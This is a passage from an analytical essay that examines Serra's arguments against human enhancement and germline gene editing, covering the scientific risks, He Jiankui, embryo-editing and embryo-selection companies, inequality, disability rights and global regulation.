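Serra's doubts about posthuman happiness rest partly on Bilbeny's idea that happiness compensates us for being mortal. At La Pedrera he also said that selfishness is incompatible with happiness, and that people become happy only if they are humble enough to accept their limits. He compared the happiness of immortals to that of Dorian Gray, Oscar Wilde's character who keeps his youth while his portrait decays. This reasoning depends on posthumans being selfish or proud. He also quoted Bilbeny's view that happiness consists in desiring, being aware of it and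 enjoying it, which an immortal could presumably do.

Diéguez observes that few people want to live for ever, although almost nobody, at any age, wants to die soon. He sees little practical point in the question because he thinks immortality is impossible. Serra agrees that it is impossible, so his argument about immortals doesn't apply to the enhancements that might become available. Diéguez thinks a few extra decades in good health, for example, would be desirable, although he doubts that they would necessarily make people happier. Even if Serra were right about happiness, that would give people a reason to refuse enhancement for themselves, but it would not by itself justify forbidding it to others.

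### The scientific case against germline editing

Serra's scientific objections are mainly to germline editing, which alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos in ways that descendants inherit. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair the break. In 2022 Serra warned that it may change DNA elsewhere and destabilise the genome, or change the right place with unintended consequences. The embryo may also become a mosaic, with the edit in only some cells, so testing a few cells doesn't reveal what the rest contain. He notes that editing ordinary body cells carries such risks too, but only the patient bears them. Drawing on the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, he also objects to the burden on women, who would go through hormone treatment, egg retrieval and risky pregnancies.

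Newer techniques have reduced some of these dangers. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reported that on 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University released a study of base editing in human embryos, a technique that cuts only one strand of the DNA and swaps a single letter. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the team changed two sites that affect cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, and found no large deletions and few small unwanted changes. But most of the edited embryos were mosaics. The embryos also survived only when the researchers delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing when they delivered it as RNA. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, and in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, explains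 that early embryos repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably. This supports Serra's worry about CRISPR as he knew it. Base editing addresses part of that worry but does not solve mosaicism.

Serra's argument about genetic diversity is weaker. He quotes the philosopher Ioana Petre's warning that editing could make the human gene pool more uniform and reduce heterozygosity, which means having two different versions of a gene. Heterozygosity can be an advantage, as when a single copy of the sickle-cell mutation protects its carrier against malaria. But a few hundred families who removed rare disease mutations would hardly change the diversity of eight billion people. The warning would apply if huge numbers of people chose the same "best" genes.

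Serra also doubts that anyone could guarantee to reverse an inherited change, whose effects may depend on other genes, new mutations and the environment. Bostrom expects our descendants to have better technology and use it to undo whatever they dislike. That might help later generations, but it would do little for the first child whose edit went wrong, because she would carry the mistake in cells throughout her body.

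### Which genes?

Serra also objects that geneticists don't know what to change, a problem that applies especially to enhancement. In 2019 he wrote that half of intelligence is heritable, and that the roughly fifty genes researchers had linked to intelligence explained only 20% of that half. He attributed the other half to the environment, including education. In 2022 he repeated the percentages from a 2018 article by the psychologists Robert Plomin and Sophie von Stumm.

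The 20% refers only to the heritable part of the variation in intelligence. If half the variation between people is heritable, the known variants explain a fifth of that half, or 10% of the total. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Predictions from these variants alone would have errors with a standard deviation of about 14 points (15 × √0.9), so they would be only slightly better than guessing the average for everyone.

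This shows how little geneticists knew in 2018, not that enhancement is impossible. On the same figures, another 40% of the variation is heritable but unexplained, and larger studies can find more of the variants behind it. These percentages also describe existing differences between people, not what editing could do. A gene that is identical in everyone explains none of those differences, yet changing it might have a large effect. Serra was right to conclude in 2019 that we were far from knowing what to modify. In 2022 he added that editing may not guarantee success because environmental factors often escape our control. The same is true of schooling, but people don't give up schooling for that reason.

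For some diseases, doctors know what to correct. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which is caused by a specific mutation in the HBB gene. Serra's argument from ignorance therefore supports his distinction between therapy and enhancement better than his argument from dignity does, but only until geneticists learn more.

### Napa and He Jiankui

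Serra cites other scientists in support. In January 2015 a conference in Napa Valley, California, discussed the new editing techniques, and in March the biologist David Baltimore and colleagues published its recommendations in *Science*. According to Serra, they strongly discouraged any clinical use of germline editing in humans and called for public discussion, transparent research on how well the techniques work, and a worldwide meeting of experts and citizens to advise on policy.

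Serra cited these recommendations at La Pedrera four days after they appeared, then turned immediately to the danger of a new species. But his summary of them concerns safety, effectiveness and public agreement. Scientists and citizens might one day meet those conditions, whereas a duty to conserve our genetic heritage would be permanent. The difference matters for inherited disease, because Serra's rule about therapy would permit a safe correction of the sickle-cell mutation in an embryo, while the bioethical codes he praised in 2013 forbid all germline changes. He doesn't say whether his rule or the codes should prevail.

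In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to protect them against HIV. Serra presents this as a breach of the caution that scientists had agreed on, and mentions the proposals that followed, including a global registry of CRISPR experiments on humans. According to Scientific American, a court later revealed a third edited child, and He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan.

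The case is hard to classify using Serra's distinction. The edit was an enhancement by Serra's definition, because the embryos were healthy and He tried to give them a new resistance, but its purpose was to prevent a disease. Serra's objection to the risk is much stronger, since He exposed healthy children to every danger Serra lists. Some people now take the lack of reported problems in the twins as evidence of safety. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that real evidence would require following edited children over the long term.

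### Embryo editing and selection in 2025 and 2026

Several American companies now want to edit embryos that would become children. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio, whose technology is meant to eliminate inherited disease or enhance desirable traits. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company Manhattan Project, which aimed to end genetic disease. After it closed, she launched Origin Genomics in March 2026 and promised to work only on severe inherited diseases, under an independent review board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its technique on cells. According to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Lucas Harrington, whose company Preventive has a similar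 aim, told investors and the public that such editing could become one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe".

Most of these plans count as therapy under Serra's distinction, but the professional bodies still oppose them. In March 2023, the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) concluded that the conditions for heritable editing "have not been met". In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. One of them, the international society ISCT (2025), cited the lack of evidence that the technique is safe, the small number of cases that need it as other therapies advance, and the lack of a global ethical consensus. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls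 heritable editing too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. That November, the three repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in response to companies that claimed the technology was ready. Their reasons are similar to those from Napa, and none depends on preserving the species.

The law has changed less than the market. According to Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*, more than forty countries had banned heritable genetic modification by 2019. The United States relies instead on a clause in its annual spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving embryos with heritable modifications. Congress has to renew the clause each year, and in 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it before the full committee put it back. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*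 reports that the spending bill for 2027 contains the clause again, as Section 734.

Laboratory research continues because it leads to no births. Newcastle University's *Base editing reveals role of master gene* (2026) describes how scientists used base editing to show that human embryos need a gene called NANOG to form the future body. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing specialist in San Diego, told Scientific American that the Columbia study could be a "gateway" to enhancement. Egli disagreed, arguing that the toxicity his team found can't be justified where there is no medical need, a position close to Serra's.

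Embryo selection is already on sale. Parents produce several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, and a company reads the embryos' DNA and ranks them without changing it. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, eye colour and intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but that this doesn't prove a real benefit. Porneso writes that professional organisations call such promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

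Serra's 10% figure allows a rough check of Nucleus's claim. The variance of genetic scores among siblings is about half that in the general population. If variants explained 10% of the variation in IQ, the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would therefore differ by about ten IQ points on average, and choosing the highest would add about five points over a random choice. If Nucleus is also comparing the highest with the lowest, its model would have to explain about 19% of the variation. These estimates are generous, because genetic scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

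Embryo selection avoids most of Serra's scientific objections. It does not cut the embryo's DNA, so it causes no off-target changes, and parents need only a prediction, not knowledge of which genes cause a trait. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, considers the effects of embryo editing on the species still unclear, but notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage. In 2019 Serra called the transhumanist defence of screening embryos for talent eugenic. His case against selection, which parents can already buy, has to rely on dignity and on how parents' choices affect other people.

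## Inequality, disability and common rules for enhancement

Serra's social argument is about how parents who select or edit an embryo affect people outside their family. In the 2013 article that Cortina and Serra reprinted in *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, he asked whether it would be fair for a few, "probably the richest", to have access to every improvement while the great majority went without. He kept returning to this question, and from 2016 he added a less familiar argument that draws on the disability movement.

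### From high prices to domination

Serra's argument has four steps, though he never sets them out together. Enhancement will be expensive. The rich will therefore get it first, and it will make them more capable as well as better off. Everyone else will fall so far behind that people will regard them as disabled. Eventually, the enhanced will rule over the rest.

He illustrates the last step mostly with films. In 2013 he cited *Gattaca*, *The Island* and *Elysium* as depictions of totalitarian societies, and said that in *Elysium* posthumans dominate and despise normal humans. But the rich in that film are fairly ordinary people who live on a space station and own machines that cure any disease, while the poor on Earth go without. The film is therefore about access to medicine, which Serra supports, and its hero makes the machines available to everyone. *Gattaca* is a better example, because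 in it parents choose the best of their own embryos and employers turn away people conceived naturally. Serra seems to have had *Gattaca* in mind in 2022, when he warned of a society of "valid" and "invalid" subjects, the terms used in the film.

In his speech at La Pedrera in March 2015, Serra cited a forecast by Oxfam Intermón, the Spanish branch of the charity Oxfam, that the world's richest 1% would own more than the other 99% in 2016. He asked his listeners to use science and technology to reverse inequalities of wealth and education, and warned of a future in which economic oligarchies oppress the majority, with or without posthumans. The Oxfam figure suggests who could outbid others for a scarce treatment, but not who would get a treatment paid for by a public health service. Forbidding enhancement would also leave much of the problem in place if oligarchies can oppress people without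 posthumans.

In their joint newspaper essay of January 2016, Serra and Cortina called it urgent to prevent enhancement from being only for the rich, or for an elite in an undemocratic "noocracy" (rule by the most intelligent) that dominates the world. They also feared that people would become technological products serving private interests, the market or war. The word "noocracy" probably comes from Cortina's 2013 article.

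Cortina also gave the clearer early account of how people without enhancements might become disabled. In an interview with the magazine Ethic about his first book with Serra, he said that technology would overcome some disabilities but create others. He pointed out that someone who speaks only one language is already at a disadvantage, and that a brain chip might one day give other people many languages without effort.

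The argument depends on how long the high price lasts, which Serra doesn't discuss. Many technologies start as luxuries and become common. Francisco Martín Ruiz, a contributor to Debate 3.0, noted that there are now mobile phones for everyone, but he imagined a microchip that needed a material so rare in nature that there would never be enough. Gemma Marfany (2025) writes that sequencing a person's genome has become affordable, and that the difficulty is now interpreting the variants and predicting their effects. A cheap technique may therefore still favour people who can pay for expert advice.

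A delay in access also matters more for embryo editing than for phones. Suppose an enhancement costs €80,000 and the price halves every five years. Families who can afford €5,000 would have to wait twenty years. An adult who wants an implant can get it when the price falls, but by then it is too late for a child whose parents couldn't afford to edit her as an embryo. Children born to these families during those twenty years would grow up without an advantage that richer children had from birth. Serra's argument is therefore strongest against the inherited changes that he most opposes.

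Governments could pay for enhancement so that it isn't limited to the rich. According to Catalán's summary, Diéguez thinks the challenge is to make enhancement egalitarian. A subsidy could even narrow existing gaps. If a safe drug helped people with poor memories more than people with good ones, and the health service offered it to everyone, the gap in memory would shrink, whereas a ban would leave it unchanged. Concern about unequal access is therefore at least as good a reason for public provision as for a ban, unless something is wrong with enhancement even when everyone can have it.

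### Functional diversity and *Singulares*

Serra thinks something is wrong with it, and his reason comes from work on disability. *Singulares* (Cortina and Serra, 2016) collects writing on disability in four parts, according to Herranz González in *Publicaciones destacadas*, a page of book notices from Spain's public social services institute. The first part is about functional diversity and enhancement, and the next two cover technologies for physical and sensory disabilities and for intellectual disabilities. The last presents projects that have used new technology to improve people's abilities and include them in society. Serra's chapter is about editing the human genome in the clinic and what today's decisions will mean for future generations.

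The activists Javier Romañach, who was tetraplegic after an injury, and Manuel Lobato proposed the term *functional diversity*. They objected to the negative meanings of words such as "disabled" and "handicapped". According to *Corporalidad, tecnología y deseo de salvación* (2024), the proposal belongs with the social model of disability, whose supporters object that medicine tries to make people normal and so imposes an ideal body. Some of them hold that a disability is purely a different way of being in the world. Foro de Vida Independiente's *Definición de diversidad funcional*, a text from the Spanish independent living movement, treats functional diversity as an inherent part of being human that affects everyone, often temporarily, as with a broken leg.

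*Esto va de respeto*, a Spanish guide to respectful language, describes "person with disability" as the most common term in institutional documents, including the UN convention on disability rights. It adds that many people prefer to put their identity first and call themselves autistic or deaf.

In his 2022 article, Serra argues that supporters of enhancement often disregard people with functional diversity, who would be among the first affected by therapeutic gene editing. He therefore endorses their demand, "nothing about us without us". He cites their warning, from an article by the journalist Erika Check Hayden, that policymakers who don't consult them and their families could use the technology in ways that harm patients and society. He also quotes Tom Shakespeare, a World Health Organization expert with achondroplasia, a genetic condition that causes short stature, on the importance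 of hearing from people with such conditions.

Serra reports that some people with disabilities are willing to use gene editing and others aren't. This is to be expected, since their conditions differ so much. A man whose inherited disease causes constant pain may want his children to escape it, while a deaf woman who shares a language and community with other deaf people may not see deafness as something to correct.

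Following Baylis, Serra argues that parents and doctors who discard embryos and foetuses with disabilities are already increasing discrimination against people who live with the same conditions, such as Down syndrome or deafness. Preventing a condition doesn't always have this effect. Women take folic acid before pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and few people think this insults anyone who has it. Selection differs because someone rejects a particular embryo for its trait. It could also harm people indirectly if fewer people had a condition and those who did found it harder to obtain support and research. That is plausible, but Serra offers no figures showing that it has happened.

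The paediatrician Josep Argemí, emeritus rector of the university where Serra had been a dean, shares Serra's fear of inequality but not his view of disability. In the article published as Almudí's *Hacia una nueva especie humana*, he fears that a minority with superior powers would subjugate the rest of humanity. But he writes that illness and disability "are not desirable", praises every effort to solve them, and hopes research will make disabled people more able. Serra also welcomes technology that helps disabled people, but he wants them to have a say in what counts as help.

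### When the unenhanced count as harmed

Serra answers the idea of enhancement for all by drawing on Trijsje Franssen, who in 2014 examined the philosopher John Harris's defence of enhancement. Harris understands disability as a "harmed condition", and Franssen argues that whether someone is harmed then depends on the alternatives. Once an enhancement exists, people without it are worse off than they might have been, so they count as disabled. On this view, parents who don't enhance their children are guilty of harming them, and adults who refuse enhancement harm themselves. Serra quotes this passage and concludes that the unenhanced would face discrimination.

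Serra uses Franssen's point to predict how people would behave, but Franssen is drawing out the consequences of a definition, so anyone who rejects the definition can reject them. A girl with ordinary hearing isn't harmed just because a device could let her hear ultrasound.

But a similar prediction is reasonable even without Harris's definition. Five centuries ago most Europeans couldn't read, and for many kinds of work it hardly mattered. Today an adult who can't read struggles to find a job or fill in a form, because almost everyone else can read and institutions rely on it. If most office workers had implants that let them absorb a contract in a minute, employers might come to expect that speed of everybody.

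A public subsidy would increase this pressure, because a free enhancement becomes harder to refuse as more people accept it. Amor Pan (2017) presents a more relaxed view of unconventional methods, in which they cause unease mainly because they are unfamiliar and still experimental, and people will treat them as ordinary tools once society has more experience of them. For Serra, the trouble would begin when people come to see them as ordinary. Cheap enhancement would address his worry about the rich but make life harder for people who refuse it.

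The example of reading also counts against Serra, since nobody concludes that schools should have taught only a few people to read. Societies made reading almost universal and still owe help to adults who can't do it. The social model suggests the same approach to enhancement, which Serra doesn't consider. Governments could require employers and public services to accommodate unenhanced people, as many already require them to accommodate people in wheelchairs.

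### Is anyone normal?

Serra asks for more than respect. His "sharper approach" is to stop distinguishing disabled people from normal ones, because everyone is different and "there is no such thing as normality". Yet earlier in the same article he gives ethical weight to the distinction between therapy and enhancement. People often explain therapy as restoring normal function, and if nobody is normal, it is hard to see what therapy restores.

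He might answer that he rejects the idea of a normal human as an ideal, but not as an average. Even the term "functional diversity" describes people by comparing how they function with how the majority does. But doctors can't use an average to decide what to treat. Surgeons rightly remove cataracts even though they are common in old age.

He can give a better answer by appealing to vulnerability. At La Pedrera he had defended improvement for people in a position of weakness, and Cortina and Serra describe his chapter in *Humanidad∞* in similar terms. A doctor who followed this idea would ask whether a condition causes pain, dependence or early death, rather than whether it is normal. Serra's definition of enhancement also allows this answer, because he mentions "pathological" and "diverse" conditions separately. Sickle-cell disease would be pathological because it hurts and kills people,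 while deafness might simply be diverse.

This removes the contradiction but makes the line harder to maintain. Ageing makes everyone vulnerable, so this test would allow much of what Serra opposes. People also disagree about which conditions are weaknesses. A deaf woman can decide for herself whether to have an implant, but an embryo can't, so parents, doctors or legislators must decide for it. Serra therefore offers the least guidance on germline editing, even though that is where he most needs a clear line.

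### Who should decide, and by what rules?

Serra's proposals are mostly about who should take part in decisions. In 2022 he wanted a guaranteed place for disabled people on ethics and policy panels. In the abstract of his 2017 talk, in *Intel·ligència artificial i transhumanisme*, he proposed that the whole of society, especially the communities that genome editing might affect, should share knowledge and decisions about it. He also asked society to recognise each person's unique contribution as an asset. At La Pedrera he hoped for a universal consensus on uses of technology that benefit everyone.

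Society as a whole and the affected communities may want different things. Suppose voters approve a programme to edit a gene that causes deafness, parents who carry the gene support it, and an association of deaf people objects. Serra doesn't say whether the association should have a veto, a vote or only a hearing. He also doesn't say who would choose representatives for communities that he knows are divided.

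Requiring consensus is even more demanding. Serra attributes the lack of a global ethical code partly to philosophical, cultural and religious differences, which public debate is unlikely to remove. If doctors had to wait until everyone agreed, the requirement would amount to an indefinite ban.

Serra draws the content of a global ethic from three UNESCO declarations. The 1997 declaration on the human genome calls for respect for everyone's dignity regardless of their genes, and states that the genome underlies the unity of the human family and is "the heritage of humanity". The 2003 declaration on genetic data states that nobody should reduce a person's identity to genetic characteristics, because education, surroundings, bonds with other people and freedom also matter. The 2005 declaration on bioethics calls for "due regard" to the effects of the life sciences on future generations, including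 their genetic constitution.

These principles support equal respect for disabled and unenhanced people, but they don't rule out enhancement. UNESCO called the genome the heritage of humanity only "in a symbolic sense", and Serra replaced those words with an ellipsis. A government could also give due regard to future generations and still approve an edit because it expected them to benefit. Serra doesn't cite Article 24 of the 1997 declaration, which is closer to his concern because it mentions germline interventions as a practice that could be contrary to human dignity.

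None of the three declarations is legally binding, but the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, also from 1997, binds the countries that have ratified it, including Spain. It allows interventions that modify the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and forbids any that aim to change the genome of descendants. These rules are very close to what Serra wants, but his 2022 article doesn't mention the convention.

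Serra is less reliable on two reports that he says focus on whether non-therapeutic interventions are acceptable if inequalities are reduced. His description partly fits the 2018 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The Council didn't restrict heritable editing to disease. It concluded that editing could be acceptable if it was consistent with the welfare of the future person and did not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. But the second condition is easier to meet than a requirement that editing reduce inequality.

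His description does not fit the 2020 report by a commission that the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society convened. The commission did not approve enhancement on condition of equality. It recommended that any country permitting heritable editing should wait until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and should at first limit it to serious diseases caused by a single gene. It also proposed an international scientific panel to assess the evidence, and a way to report concerns about research that breaks the rules. Serra mentions proposals for a global registry and an observatory, but he doesn't say what powers they should have.

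Serra also assumes that common rules would hold transhumanism back. *Transhumanismo y gobernanza global de la edición del genoma humano* (Santos, 2023) analyses texts on transhumanism and on the global governance of genome editing, and discusses their common themes. If regulators share some of the movement's assumptions, global rules might permit more than Serra expects.

His proposals are least detailed on inequality. In 2013 he asked for regulations that respect liberty, equality and fraternity, but transhumanists also appeal to liberty when they defend parents' reproductive choices, and he doesn't say which principle should prevail when they conflict. He doesn't discuss whether health services should pay for an enhancement that proves safe, or what to do about families who travel to countries with looser laws. A national ban could even produce the inequality he fears, because only the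 rich could afford to go abroad.
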